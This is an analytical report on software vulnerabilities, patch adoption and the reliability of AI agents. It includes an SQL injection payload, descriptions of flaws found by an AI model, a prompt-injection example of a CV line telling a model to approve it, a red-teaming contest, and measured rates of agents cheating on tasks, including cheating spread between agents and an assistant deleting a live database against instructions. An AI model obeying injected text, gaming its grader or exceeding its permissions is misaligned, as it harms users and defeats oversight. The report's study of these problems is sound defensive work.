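Security flaws are often found slowly at first, although reliability growth would lead us to expect the most discoveries just after release. In 2010, *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, by Clark, Frei and colleagues, examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs. In 62% of the releases, the wait for the first publicly reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect and think it lasts until attackers have learned how the program works.

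The effect is moderate. If people found flaws at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would still be the longer one in half of the releases. The 700 releases are also not independent tests, because one discovery can be the first known flaw in several versions at once.

The best evidence that familiarity with the code matters is that about 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions of the same program. The honeymoon also tended to be longer, relative to the wait for the second flaw, when the first flaw was in new code. Years of use expose the common faults in old code, which is why engineers usually regard it as the safest to reuse, but those years also give attackers time to study it.

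Another possible explanation is that a new release has few users at first, so fewer people have a reason to attack it. Rescorla suggested this to explain the early rise in discoveries in his data. Either way, a few months without a reported flaw are poor evidence that a new product is secure.

### Four years in the code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how long flaws last. It covers more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. For 1,171 of them, other researchers or the projects themselves had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. For the rest, Alexopoulos and colleagues used the age of the code around each fix to estimate when the flaw was introduced. This method is often wrong by years for a single flaw, but its average error was only 117 days when tested against the known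 dates.

Flaws lasted an average of 4.1 years before developers fixed them. Project averages ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to 8.7 years in the network tool Tcpdump. The average was 4.7 years in the Linux kernel and 7.1 in the encryption library OpenSSL. Flaws tend to be older in projects whose code is older, so these averages are not a ranking of the projects by quality.

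The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4.1 years, so a flaw has about a 22% chance of being fixed in any given year, however long it has already survived. This differs from ordinary reliability growth, in which the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear. Alexopoulos and colleagues infer that people find the flaws in a project in random order. But they could study only flaws that somebody had found, and there may be others that are much harder to find.

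Such slow discovery makes recent code look safer than it is. At this rate, people would find only 22% of a release's flaws in its first year and 70% within five years. Shi and colleagues measured each release by the flaws people had found by 2020, so the newest releases had been examined for the least time. This bias could explain some of the improvement they reported.

The average age of the flaws that developers fix has been rising by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is probably because the code is getting older while programmers add flaws about as fast as before. If programmers were adding fewer, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of the fixes and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it has stayed exponential. They also found that code with a flaw is younger on average than other code. In Chromium that gap is widening, so the oldest parts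 of a program may eventually become fairly safe.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Open-source projects widely adopted modern fuzzing tools around 2016. The average lifetime of memory errors in the Linux kernel did not follow the pattern the researchers expected, which was a rise as the tools exposed many old errors and then a fall as they caught new ones early. The test probably understates the effect of fuzzing, because developers fix many of the errors it finds before the next release and never record them as vulnerabilities. One fuzzing tool alone had led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux.

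### What a cheap search found in 2026

In 2026 AI made searching for flaws much cheaper and more thorough, which provided a new test of how many remain in old code. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities with little human help. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the results.

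In OpenBSD, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When a computer receives data, it reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD didn't check that the start of a reported range was valid. An attacker could give a starting number about two billion away from any valid one, too far for the program to compare correctly. OpenBSD then treated the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

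Normal network traffic never contains such a number, so ordinary use would never have exposed this flaw. It was in OpenBSD for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and for nearly all of the 22 years that Shi and colleagues covered, but neither study could count it. The low number of reports in those later years didn't mean that few flaws remained.

The second example, in the video software FFmpeg, shows why automated tests can miss a flaw in code they run repeatedly. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A normal frame has a handful of slices. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 of them, FFmpeg can't distinguish a real slice from an empty position and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw was 16 years old and automated tools had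 run the line of code containing it five million times. None of those runs used the number that causes the error. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program.

These searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. At these prices, both Paddy, the attacker in Anderson's example, and Brian, the defender, can afford far more searching than before.

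Firefox gives some idea of how much a better search changes the number of flaws found. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It then fixed 271 more flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. Shi and colleagues had counted about 180 a year, though they may have defined a vulnerability differently.

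The most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, the model found a flaw and used it to take complete control of a server over the network without a password. One comparison proves little, but it fits the view that OpenBSD's developers, over decades of work, had already removed the most dangerous flaws or limited the harm they could do.

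### How many of the reported flaws have patches

Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic's models find flaws in open-source programs, the company reports them to the maintainers, who look after the programs and are often volunteers. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

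| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, but even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers had fixed only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. A patch in this table means a fix that maintainers have released, which many users may not have installed.

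Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. When maintainers did fix a serious flaw, it took them two weeks on average.

How quickly flaws get fixed seems to depend heavily on who has to fix them. Mozilla promptly fixed 271 flaws in its own product. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers, according to Anthropic. This fits the economic argument that makers fix faults faster when they bear the losses from leaving them unfixed. When a bank runs a volunteer's free program, fixing a reported bug is more work for the volunteer but mostly benefits the bank.

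Critics doubt the figures are as impressive as they look. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, points out in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's public list of individual findings marked only 217 as fixed in November, not 629. That list is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. It knew of attacks using only two of them.

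Many of the findings are also less serious than the model's ratings suggest. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed that 94% of the findings they reviewed were real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still awaiting a decision. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both the model and the maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even if a large share of the findings is discounted, thousands of real flaws remain in programs that people had used and tested for years.

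The public list is also evidence of how often different people find the same flaw. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates. VulnCheck takes these to be mostly flaws that other people found first, although some could be flaws the model reported more than once. If VulnCheck is right, searchers now find the same flaws far more often than Anderson's example assumes. That would weaken Rescorla's case for not disclosing flaws, because an attacker with a similar model would probably find many of the same ones. Patches would also help defenders more, because each would be more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used.

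### Removing a whole class of flaw

A patch removes one flaw but doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistake again. Changing the programming language can prevent a whole class of mistakes. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and most of Firefox are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for this automatically. If FFmpeg had been written in Rust, the program would normally have stopped before its stray write damaged anything.

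Google's Android is the best-known example of the change. Around 2019, Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. By its own figures, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't shrink only because other flaws increased. By 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release.

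Google could make such progress without rewriting the old code because known flaws are concentrated in new code. At the average rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, a program that stopped acquiring memory errors would still have about 30% of its old ones after five years. That calculation covers only flaws that people eventually find with existing search methods. Android still contains a lot of old C and C++, and a better search could find errors there that earlier searches missed, as happened in OpenBSD.

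Memory-safe languages let programmers switch off the memory checks for short passages, because code that controls hardware has to handle memory directly. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one such passage of a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers. Programmers at least know where these passages are and can examine them closely.

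Other flaws have nothing to do with memory. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, a Claude model found a way to bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a flaw that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Managing memory correctly doesn't prevent flaws like these, so developers have to find and patch them one at a time.

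## How far known security fixes have spread across the web

Patches are easy to copy, but that isn't enough to spread them across the web. A few fixes have come close to reaching nearly every server within days, while others are still missing from some servers after more than 25 years.

### How researchers scan the internet

Most of the internet still uses an addressing system called IPv4, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. In 2013 Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman of the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that can send a short message to every public IPv4 address from one computer in under 45 minutes and record which ones reply. It goes through the addresses in random order so that no network receives a sudden burst of messages. A second program then connects to the machines that replied to find out what software they run.

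Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* uses the version numbers that many servers disclose to follow the patching of a flaw in PHP, the language in which many websites are written. The flaw was made public in October 2026. The tracker counts a server as patched only if an earlier scan found the same server running an affected version, so that it doesn't count servers that were switched off as patched. PHP's developers have released no fix for version 8.1 or older, so owners of servers running those versions have to move to a newer one.

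A version number doesn't always show whether software has its security fixes, because some servers hide the number and some suppliers add fixes to an old version without changing it. *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise* (Rijo, 2026) reports a hosting company's analysis of 44 million sites built with WordPress, a popular program for running websites. But when WordPress fixed two serious flaws in July 2026, it released patches for two older versions as well as the current one. A site with the newest patch for an older version is outdated but protected, so the share of vulnerable sites may be much lower than 88%.

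Scans also miss many machines. They can't reach most devices behind firewalls or on private networks, such as a hospital's infusion pumps. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has too many addresses to scan them all. Some networks block scanners, and *On the Origin of Scanning* (2020) found that a scan from a single place missed roughly 2% to 8% of ordinary web servers. One address can also host thousands of websites, so the share of servers with a fix may differ from the share of sites. A scan can identify a server's software but seldom finds mistakes in a site's own code. Finding those usually means trying to break in, which is illegal in many countries without the owner's permission.

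### Encrypted connections took 20 years to become normal

The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and the site presents a certificate to prove that it controls its domain name. Without HTTPS, anyone who controls part of the network, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read what a visitor sends or change what the visitor sees.

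For two decades, most of the web did not use HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020.

Before December 2015, website owners usually had to buy a certificate to offer HTTPS, install it by hand and remember to renew it. That month, a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through software that automates the whole process. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. Google had also encouraged encryption since 2014 by ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Its Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "Not secure" in 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted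 pages in 2018. Hosting companies also switched on HTTPS for millions of customers who hadn't asked for it.

These changes overlapped, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But free certificates probably explain more of the growth in encrypted sites than in encrypted page loads, which are what Chrome's figure counts. A few very large sites receive a big share of page loads, and large companies could always afford certificates. If ten sites receive half of all page loads and all ten switch to HTTPS, Chrome's figure rises by up to 50 percentage points even if no other site switches.

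Progress then nearly stopped. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificates for these are hard to get because the same private address can refer to different devices on different networks. Leaving private addresses out raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux computers and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Many of the other unencrypted connections go to old addresses that immediately forward visitors to an encrypted page. Thompson and colleagues say that switching "simply has not received attention" at many of the companies responsible, though it isn't especially hard for them. An attacker needs only one unencrypted connection to send a visitor to a malicious page.

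In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. Chrome's old label for these sites often went unnoticed, and it appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on October 21, 2026 that the change had gone ahead on schedule and now applied to all users by default. In Google's earlier trial, the median user saw less than one of the new warnings a week. Users can still continue to the site or turn the warnings off, and Google has not yet published figures on how many sites have switched to HTTPS as a result.

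HTTPS protects only the connection. Criminals can easily get free certificates for fraudulent sites, so 99% coverage doesn't mean that 99% of page loads are safe.

### Heartbleed: fast patching, then a plateau

On April 7, 2014, researchers announced a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, the encryption library that many HTTPS servers used. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short text, and the other would send it back. The sender stated the text's length, but OpenSSL didn't check whether it was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key, which an impostor could use to pose as the site.

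Durumeric, Li and colleagues (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) began scanning servers two days after the bug was disclosed. They sent an invalid message that vulnerable versions answered and patched ones ignored, without extracting any secrets. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The share fell to 11% after two days and 3% after almost two months. Owners had therefore fixed at least half of the vulnerable sites within two days, and between 88% and 95% within two months.

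Most of that progress came in the first two weeks. The security researcher Robert Graham, who scanned the whole internet, not just popular sites, found about 600,000 vulnerable servers at first, 318,000 a month later and 309,000 a month after that. Many of the remaining machines were devices such as printers and storage drives, whose owners may not have known they contained OpenSSL. Nearly three years after the announcement, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable services.

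Durumeric and colleagues recorded the first attempts to use the flaw within a day of the announcement, and thieves took about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency before it secured its site. A site that had leaked its private key also needed a new key and certificate, because the patch couldn't make the old key secret again. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the same key. Scans for the flaw therefore overstate how many sites had recovered.

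An experiment during the plateau suggests that inattention was part of the problem. Researchers emailed the operators of some vulnerable networks and held back the emails to others. After eight days, 39.5% of the notified group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the rest. Most of the notified operators still hadn't patched, even though Heartbleed was one of the most widely reported flaws in history. Operators are likely to patch less famous flaws more slowly.

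### SQL injection and its remedy

Many websites keep their information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a clinic's website looks up patients by name, and its programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
command = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If a visitor types `Smith`, the database looks for patients called Smith. But if the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the command becomes:

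```
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the database returns every patient's record. This is SQL injection, and it resembles prompt injection in that the system follows instructions hidden in what should be data. A parameterized query prevents it by sending the command and the name separately:

```
command = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?"
database.run(command, name)
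```

The database now searches for a patient whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The question mark can stand only for a value, so if visitors can also choose which column to sort by, the programmer completes the fix by checking their choice against a fixed list.

Jeff Forristal publicly described SQL injection in *Phrack*, a hackers' magazine, in December 1998. Java programmers had been able to prevent it with parameterized queries since 1997. But PHP's original functions for MySQL, a popular database, didn't support these queries, and PHP included those functions until 2015. Beginners could therefore still learn the unsafe method years after experts knew about the attack.

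Experienced programmers still introduce SQL injection flaws. WordPress had to fix one in its own code in July 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2026-60137* (2026) explains that WordPress inserted one search setting directly into the database command if it arrived as text. Combined with a second flaw, this one let an attacker run code on a standard WordPress site without logging in. It affected version 6.8, released in April 2025, and later versions, so it was probably a recent mistake.

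The patch for that flaw spread by a much better route than the general remedy. According to Wordfence's *PSA* (2026), WordPress released it on July 17 and started automatic updates for vulnerable sites. WordPress's co-founder wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that hosting companies and network operators had already blocked the attack for the "vast majority" of sites. The speed mattered because, four days after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those used in real attacks. However, University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned staff that sites in two of the university's hosting systems wouldn't receive the update automatically.

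### What the CWE Top 25 measures

People often cite the CWE Top 25, a yearly ranking of software weaknesses by the American research nonprofit MITRE, as evidence that SQL injection persists. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. In cross-site scripting, a website includes an attacker's input in a page without making it harmless, and other visitors' browsers run it as code.

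MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the 2025 ranking used 39,080 published vulnerability records from June 2024 to June 2025. Each type of weakness gets a score of *F* × *S* × 100. *F* rescales the number of records so that the rarest type gets 0 and the most common gets 1, and *S* does the same for average severity. If the counts run from 0 to 8,000 and the severity ratings from 2 to 10, a weakness with 2,000 records and an average severity of 8 has an *F* of 0.25 and an *S* of 0.75, so it scores 18.75.

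In practice, the number of records affects the ranking much more than severity does. *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) found this imbalance in an earlier version of the ranking and proposed a revised formula to reduce it.

Counts of recorded flaws, like adverse event reports for medical devices, are a poor measure of danger. A weakness can rank high without affecting a large share of websites, because a flaw normally gets one record whether ten sites or ten million use the program, and a flaw in code that a company wrote for its own site usually gets none. Counts also rise when more people look for flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than the year before and over 3,000 more for cross-site scripting, but the total number of records had also grown, and MITRE had changed how it sorted them.

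The ranking is different for flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) covers 182 such flaws, and it ranks cross-site scripting tenth and leaves SQL injection out of the top ten. Automated tools may find SQL injection easily, which would produce many records of flaws that nobody attacks. But investigators miss some attacks, so SQL injection's absence from the top ten doesn't mean it is harmless.

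Some evidence suggests that injection flaws have become less common. The nonprofit OWASP ranks web security problems partly by the share of tested applications that have each one. It put injection first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, even though the category has also included cross-site scripting since 2021. But the tested applications may be safer than most, because they belong to organizations that check their software, and injection's rank could have fallen because other problems became more common. Most likely, the fix reached much of the web but never became universal.

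The Top 25 can at least show which mistakes programmers keep making. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organizational culture for the persistence of these types, since programmers already know how to avoid them.

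A newer ranking may come soon. CISA announced the 2025 list on December 11, 2025, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) mentioned no 2026 edition as of late November.

### DNSSEC: early adopters gained little

When someone types a website's name, the browser asks a server called a resolver for the site's numerical address. The resolver gets the answer from the domain name system (DNS), which originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. An attacker who forges an answer can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, first published as a standard in 1997 and redesigned in 2005, adds a digital signature to each answer so the resolver can reject forgeries.

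*A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) found DNSSEC signatures on only about 1% of domain names ending in .com, .net or .org. Almost a third of the signed names lacked a record needed to check the signatures. Of the resolvers in the study, 82% requested the data needed to check signatures, but only 12% checked them.

DNSSEC protects a visitor only if the site's owner signs the name and the visitor's resolver checks the signature. If 1% of lookups involve a signed name and 12% go through a resolver that checks, and the two are unrelated, DNSSEC protects about one lookup in 800. The real share was probably different, because some resolvers serve millions of people and others only a few. But site owners who signed early and operators whose resolvers checked signatures early got little protection. HTTPS didn't have this problem,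 because browsers could already check certificates, so the first site to buy one could protect all its visitors.

Early adopters also took a risk. If a site's owner makes a mistake with its signatures, resolvers that check them treat the site as forged, while resolvers that don't check them still return its address. In January 2012 NASA made such a mistake, and customers of Comcast, an internet provider that had recently started checking signatures, couldn't reach NASA's website. Some of them accused Comcast of blocking it.

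The Netherlands and Sweden show that a small payment could overcome much of this reluctance. The organizations that manage names ending in .nl and .se gave a discount on signed names. In a second 2017 study, *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, Chung and colleagues found that about half of the names in each country were signed. The companies that sell names could collect the discount on every customer's name, so they had a financial reason to automate the signing. Other differences may also have helped, but the technology was the same as for .com.

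Low adoption of DNSSEC is only partly a failure, however, because HTTPS provides some of the same protection. A false site normally can't present a valid certificate for the real site's name. The extra benefit of DNSSEC shrank as HTTPS spread.

### Who could impose the fix, who paid and who benefited

| | Who could impose it | Who paid | Who benefited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Browser makers and large hosting companies | Website owners, and donors to Let's Encrypt | Visitors to each site that adopted it | 95–99% of Chrome page loads, after about 25 years |
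| Heartbleed patch | Each server's operator | The operator | The operator and its users | 88–95% of vulnerable popular sites within two months |
| Parameterized queries | Whoever controls the site's code | The site's programmers | The owner and people whose data it holds | Common, but missing from some new code after 27 years |
| DNSSEC | Nobody for the whole web | Owners of names and operators of resolvers | Visitors, if both sides took part | About 1% of .com names, but half of .nl and .se, in 2017 |

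Anderson's argument that people underinvest in security when others bear the harm fits DNSSEC well. It also fits the slow start of HTTPS, since the visitor suffers most when somebody reads the traffic. It explains the persistence of SQL injection less well, because a company that loses its customer database suffers too, and a parameterized query takes hardly more work than an unsafe one.

A better explanation for SQL injection is that programmers have to apply the remedy every time they write a database command. If a site has 500 commands and its programmers get each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 39%. An organization can use software to catch these mistakes. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a database library at Google that accepts only commands made from text fixed in the program. A programmer who tries to add a visitor's input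 to a command gets an error before the program runs, but Google can enforce this only in its own code.

Browser makers have far more power over certificates, because every visitor's browser checks them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer's ECDSA P-256 key. From March 15, 2027, visitors to sites that still use these certificates will see a full-page warning. Owners have about 15 weeks to switch, whereas the weak MD5 fingerprint stayed in use for decades. Google also urges owners to replace their own P-256 keys but has set no deadline. A browser cannot check how a website builds its database commands, so no similar warning could force owners to fix SQL injection.

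HTTPS therefore only partly supports the claim that technologies become safe without outside force. The American government ordered its own agencies to adopt HTTPS in 2015, but no general mandate required private websites to do so. Most of the pressure on those sites came from companies that controlled how people reached them. Website owners could adopt HTTPS from the 1990s, but most did so only after these companies made it easy and made sites without it look unsafe.

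## Tests and incident records of deployed AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm because it makes an ordinary mistake, such as refunding a customer $500 instead of $50, because an outsider tricks it, or because it breaks a rule to finish its task. Progress on one of these hazards is weak evidence of progress on the others. An agent that rarely gets a refund wrong may still obey a fraudster's email, and a filter that blocks such emails won't stop the agent from breaking rules. So far, the clearest evidence of improvement is for ordinary mistakes.

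### Prompt injection may never have a complete fix

Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads this line, called a prompt injection, with the rest of the CV and may obey it. The worst outcome here is probably a wasted interview, but a similar line in an email could do far more damage if the agent reading it can also send money or open private files.

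In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article uses this example to argue that the two attacks need different remedies. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the two separately. A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Nothing built into the model marks some tokens as instructions and the rest as data.

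Developers can defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritize its user's instructions, labeling outside text as data, or running a second program that looks for attacks. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder but can't create the missing boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

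The article advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the agent can do afterwards. One rule is that an agent reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose access to its owner's files, and ordinary software would enforce this regardless of the model's output. But people want agents that can read a message and act on it, so companies will be tempted to allow more access than the rule permits.

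David C's argument is about what developers can guarantee. A model without a firm boundary could still resist nearly every attack, much as office workers do with fraudulent emails. But attackers can repeat an attack against many agents with little effort. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it to 10,000 agents can expect about ten successes.

In spring 2025, the security startup Gray Swan (2025) worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to run a month-long public contest in which people attacked 22 language models, trying to make agents carry out 44 harmful behaviors. About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 20 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The real number must have varied a great deal, because some entrants were more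 skilled than others and some models were probably much easier to attack.

The contest doesn't show whether newer models are harder to trick. A fair comparison would have the same people attack an old model and a new one, and let them invent new attacks on each. Repeating only the old attacks could make the new model look harder to trick than it is, since its developer may have trained it to resist them. Developers may well have made progress since 2025, but they still have to plan for attacks that succeed.

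### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

The evidence on ordinary mistakes is better, because researchers have given successive models the same tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required agents to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. Another set had 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Each agent attempted every task five times.

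Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while another succeeds at each of the ten tasks 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate, but users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

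The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent performs when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words a request differently. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall score improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on the more open-ended ones.

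The agents usually coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when a request was worded differently. Recent models were better at judging their overall success rate, though on the open-ended tasks they were no better at recognizing which answers were wrong. For example, an agent that is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time has judged its success rate perfectly, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

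The newest models also broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave violations out of the overall score because averaging could hide a rare disaster behind good performance elsewhere. The headline result, that reliability barely improved, therefore leaves out one of the clearest improvements in the study.

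This is good evidence that newer agents make fewer harmful mistakes, at least on tasks like these. The case for iterative deployment also requires that experience from earlier releases caused the improvement. These results don't show that, because developers also changed the models' size and training. The sample is also small, with only 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks). By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.3%. Repeating the same tasks also gives less information than testing 130 different ones would.

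Small tests are a particular problem because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes, most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 10,000 tasks. Ninety-nine of the failures cost $10 each, and in the other the agent deletes a company's records, which costs $1 million. That one failure accounts for 99.9% of the loss, but a test of 130 runs would have only about a 1.3% chance of including it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

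### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes break rules because it helps them complete a task. In what researchers call reward hacking, an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. An agent that cheats this way may look more capable than it is, so more skill doesn't necessarily reduce the problem.

UK AISI has measured how often several models cheat on cybersecurity tasks. It counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for its Mythos Preview. OpenAI's rate shows no clear improvement over the three successive versions, though three are too few to establish a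 trend.

UK AISI describes its results as lower bounds, since the AI system that checked the agents' work may have missed some cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own counts of cheating. Cheating can also become more dangerous even if its rate stays constant. UK AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more harm and are harder to detect.

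### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's results, so testing an agent alone may underestimate how often it will cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, as if a test of an adding program required 2 plus 2 to equal 5. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or stop and report the error. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

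Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Most of the agents used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Agent worked alone | 7% |
| Agent worked alone, knowing that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Agent saw a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
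| Agent saw an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Agent saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

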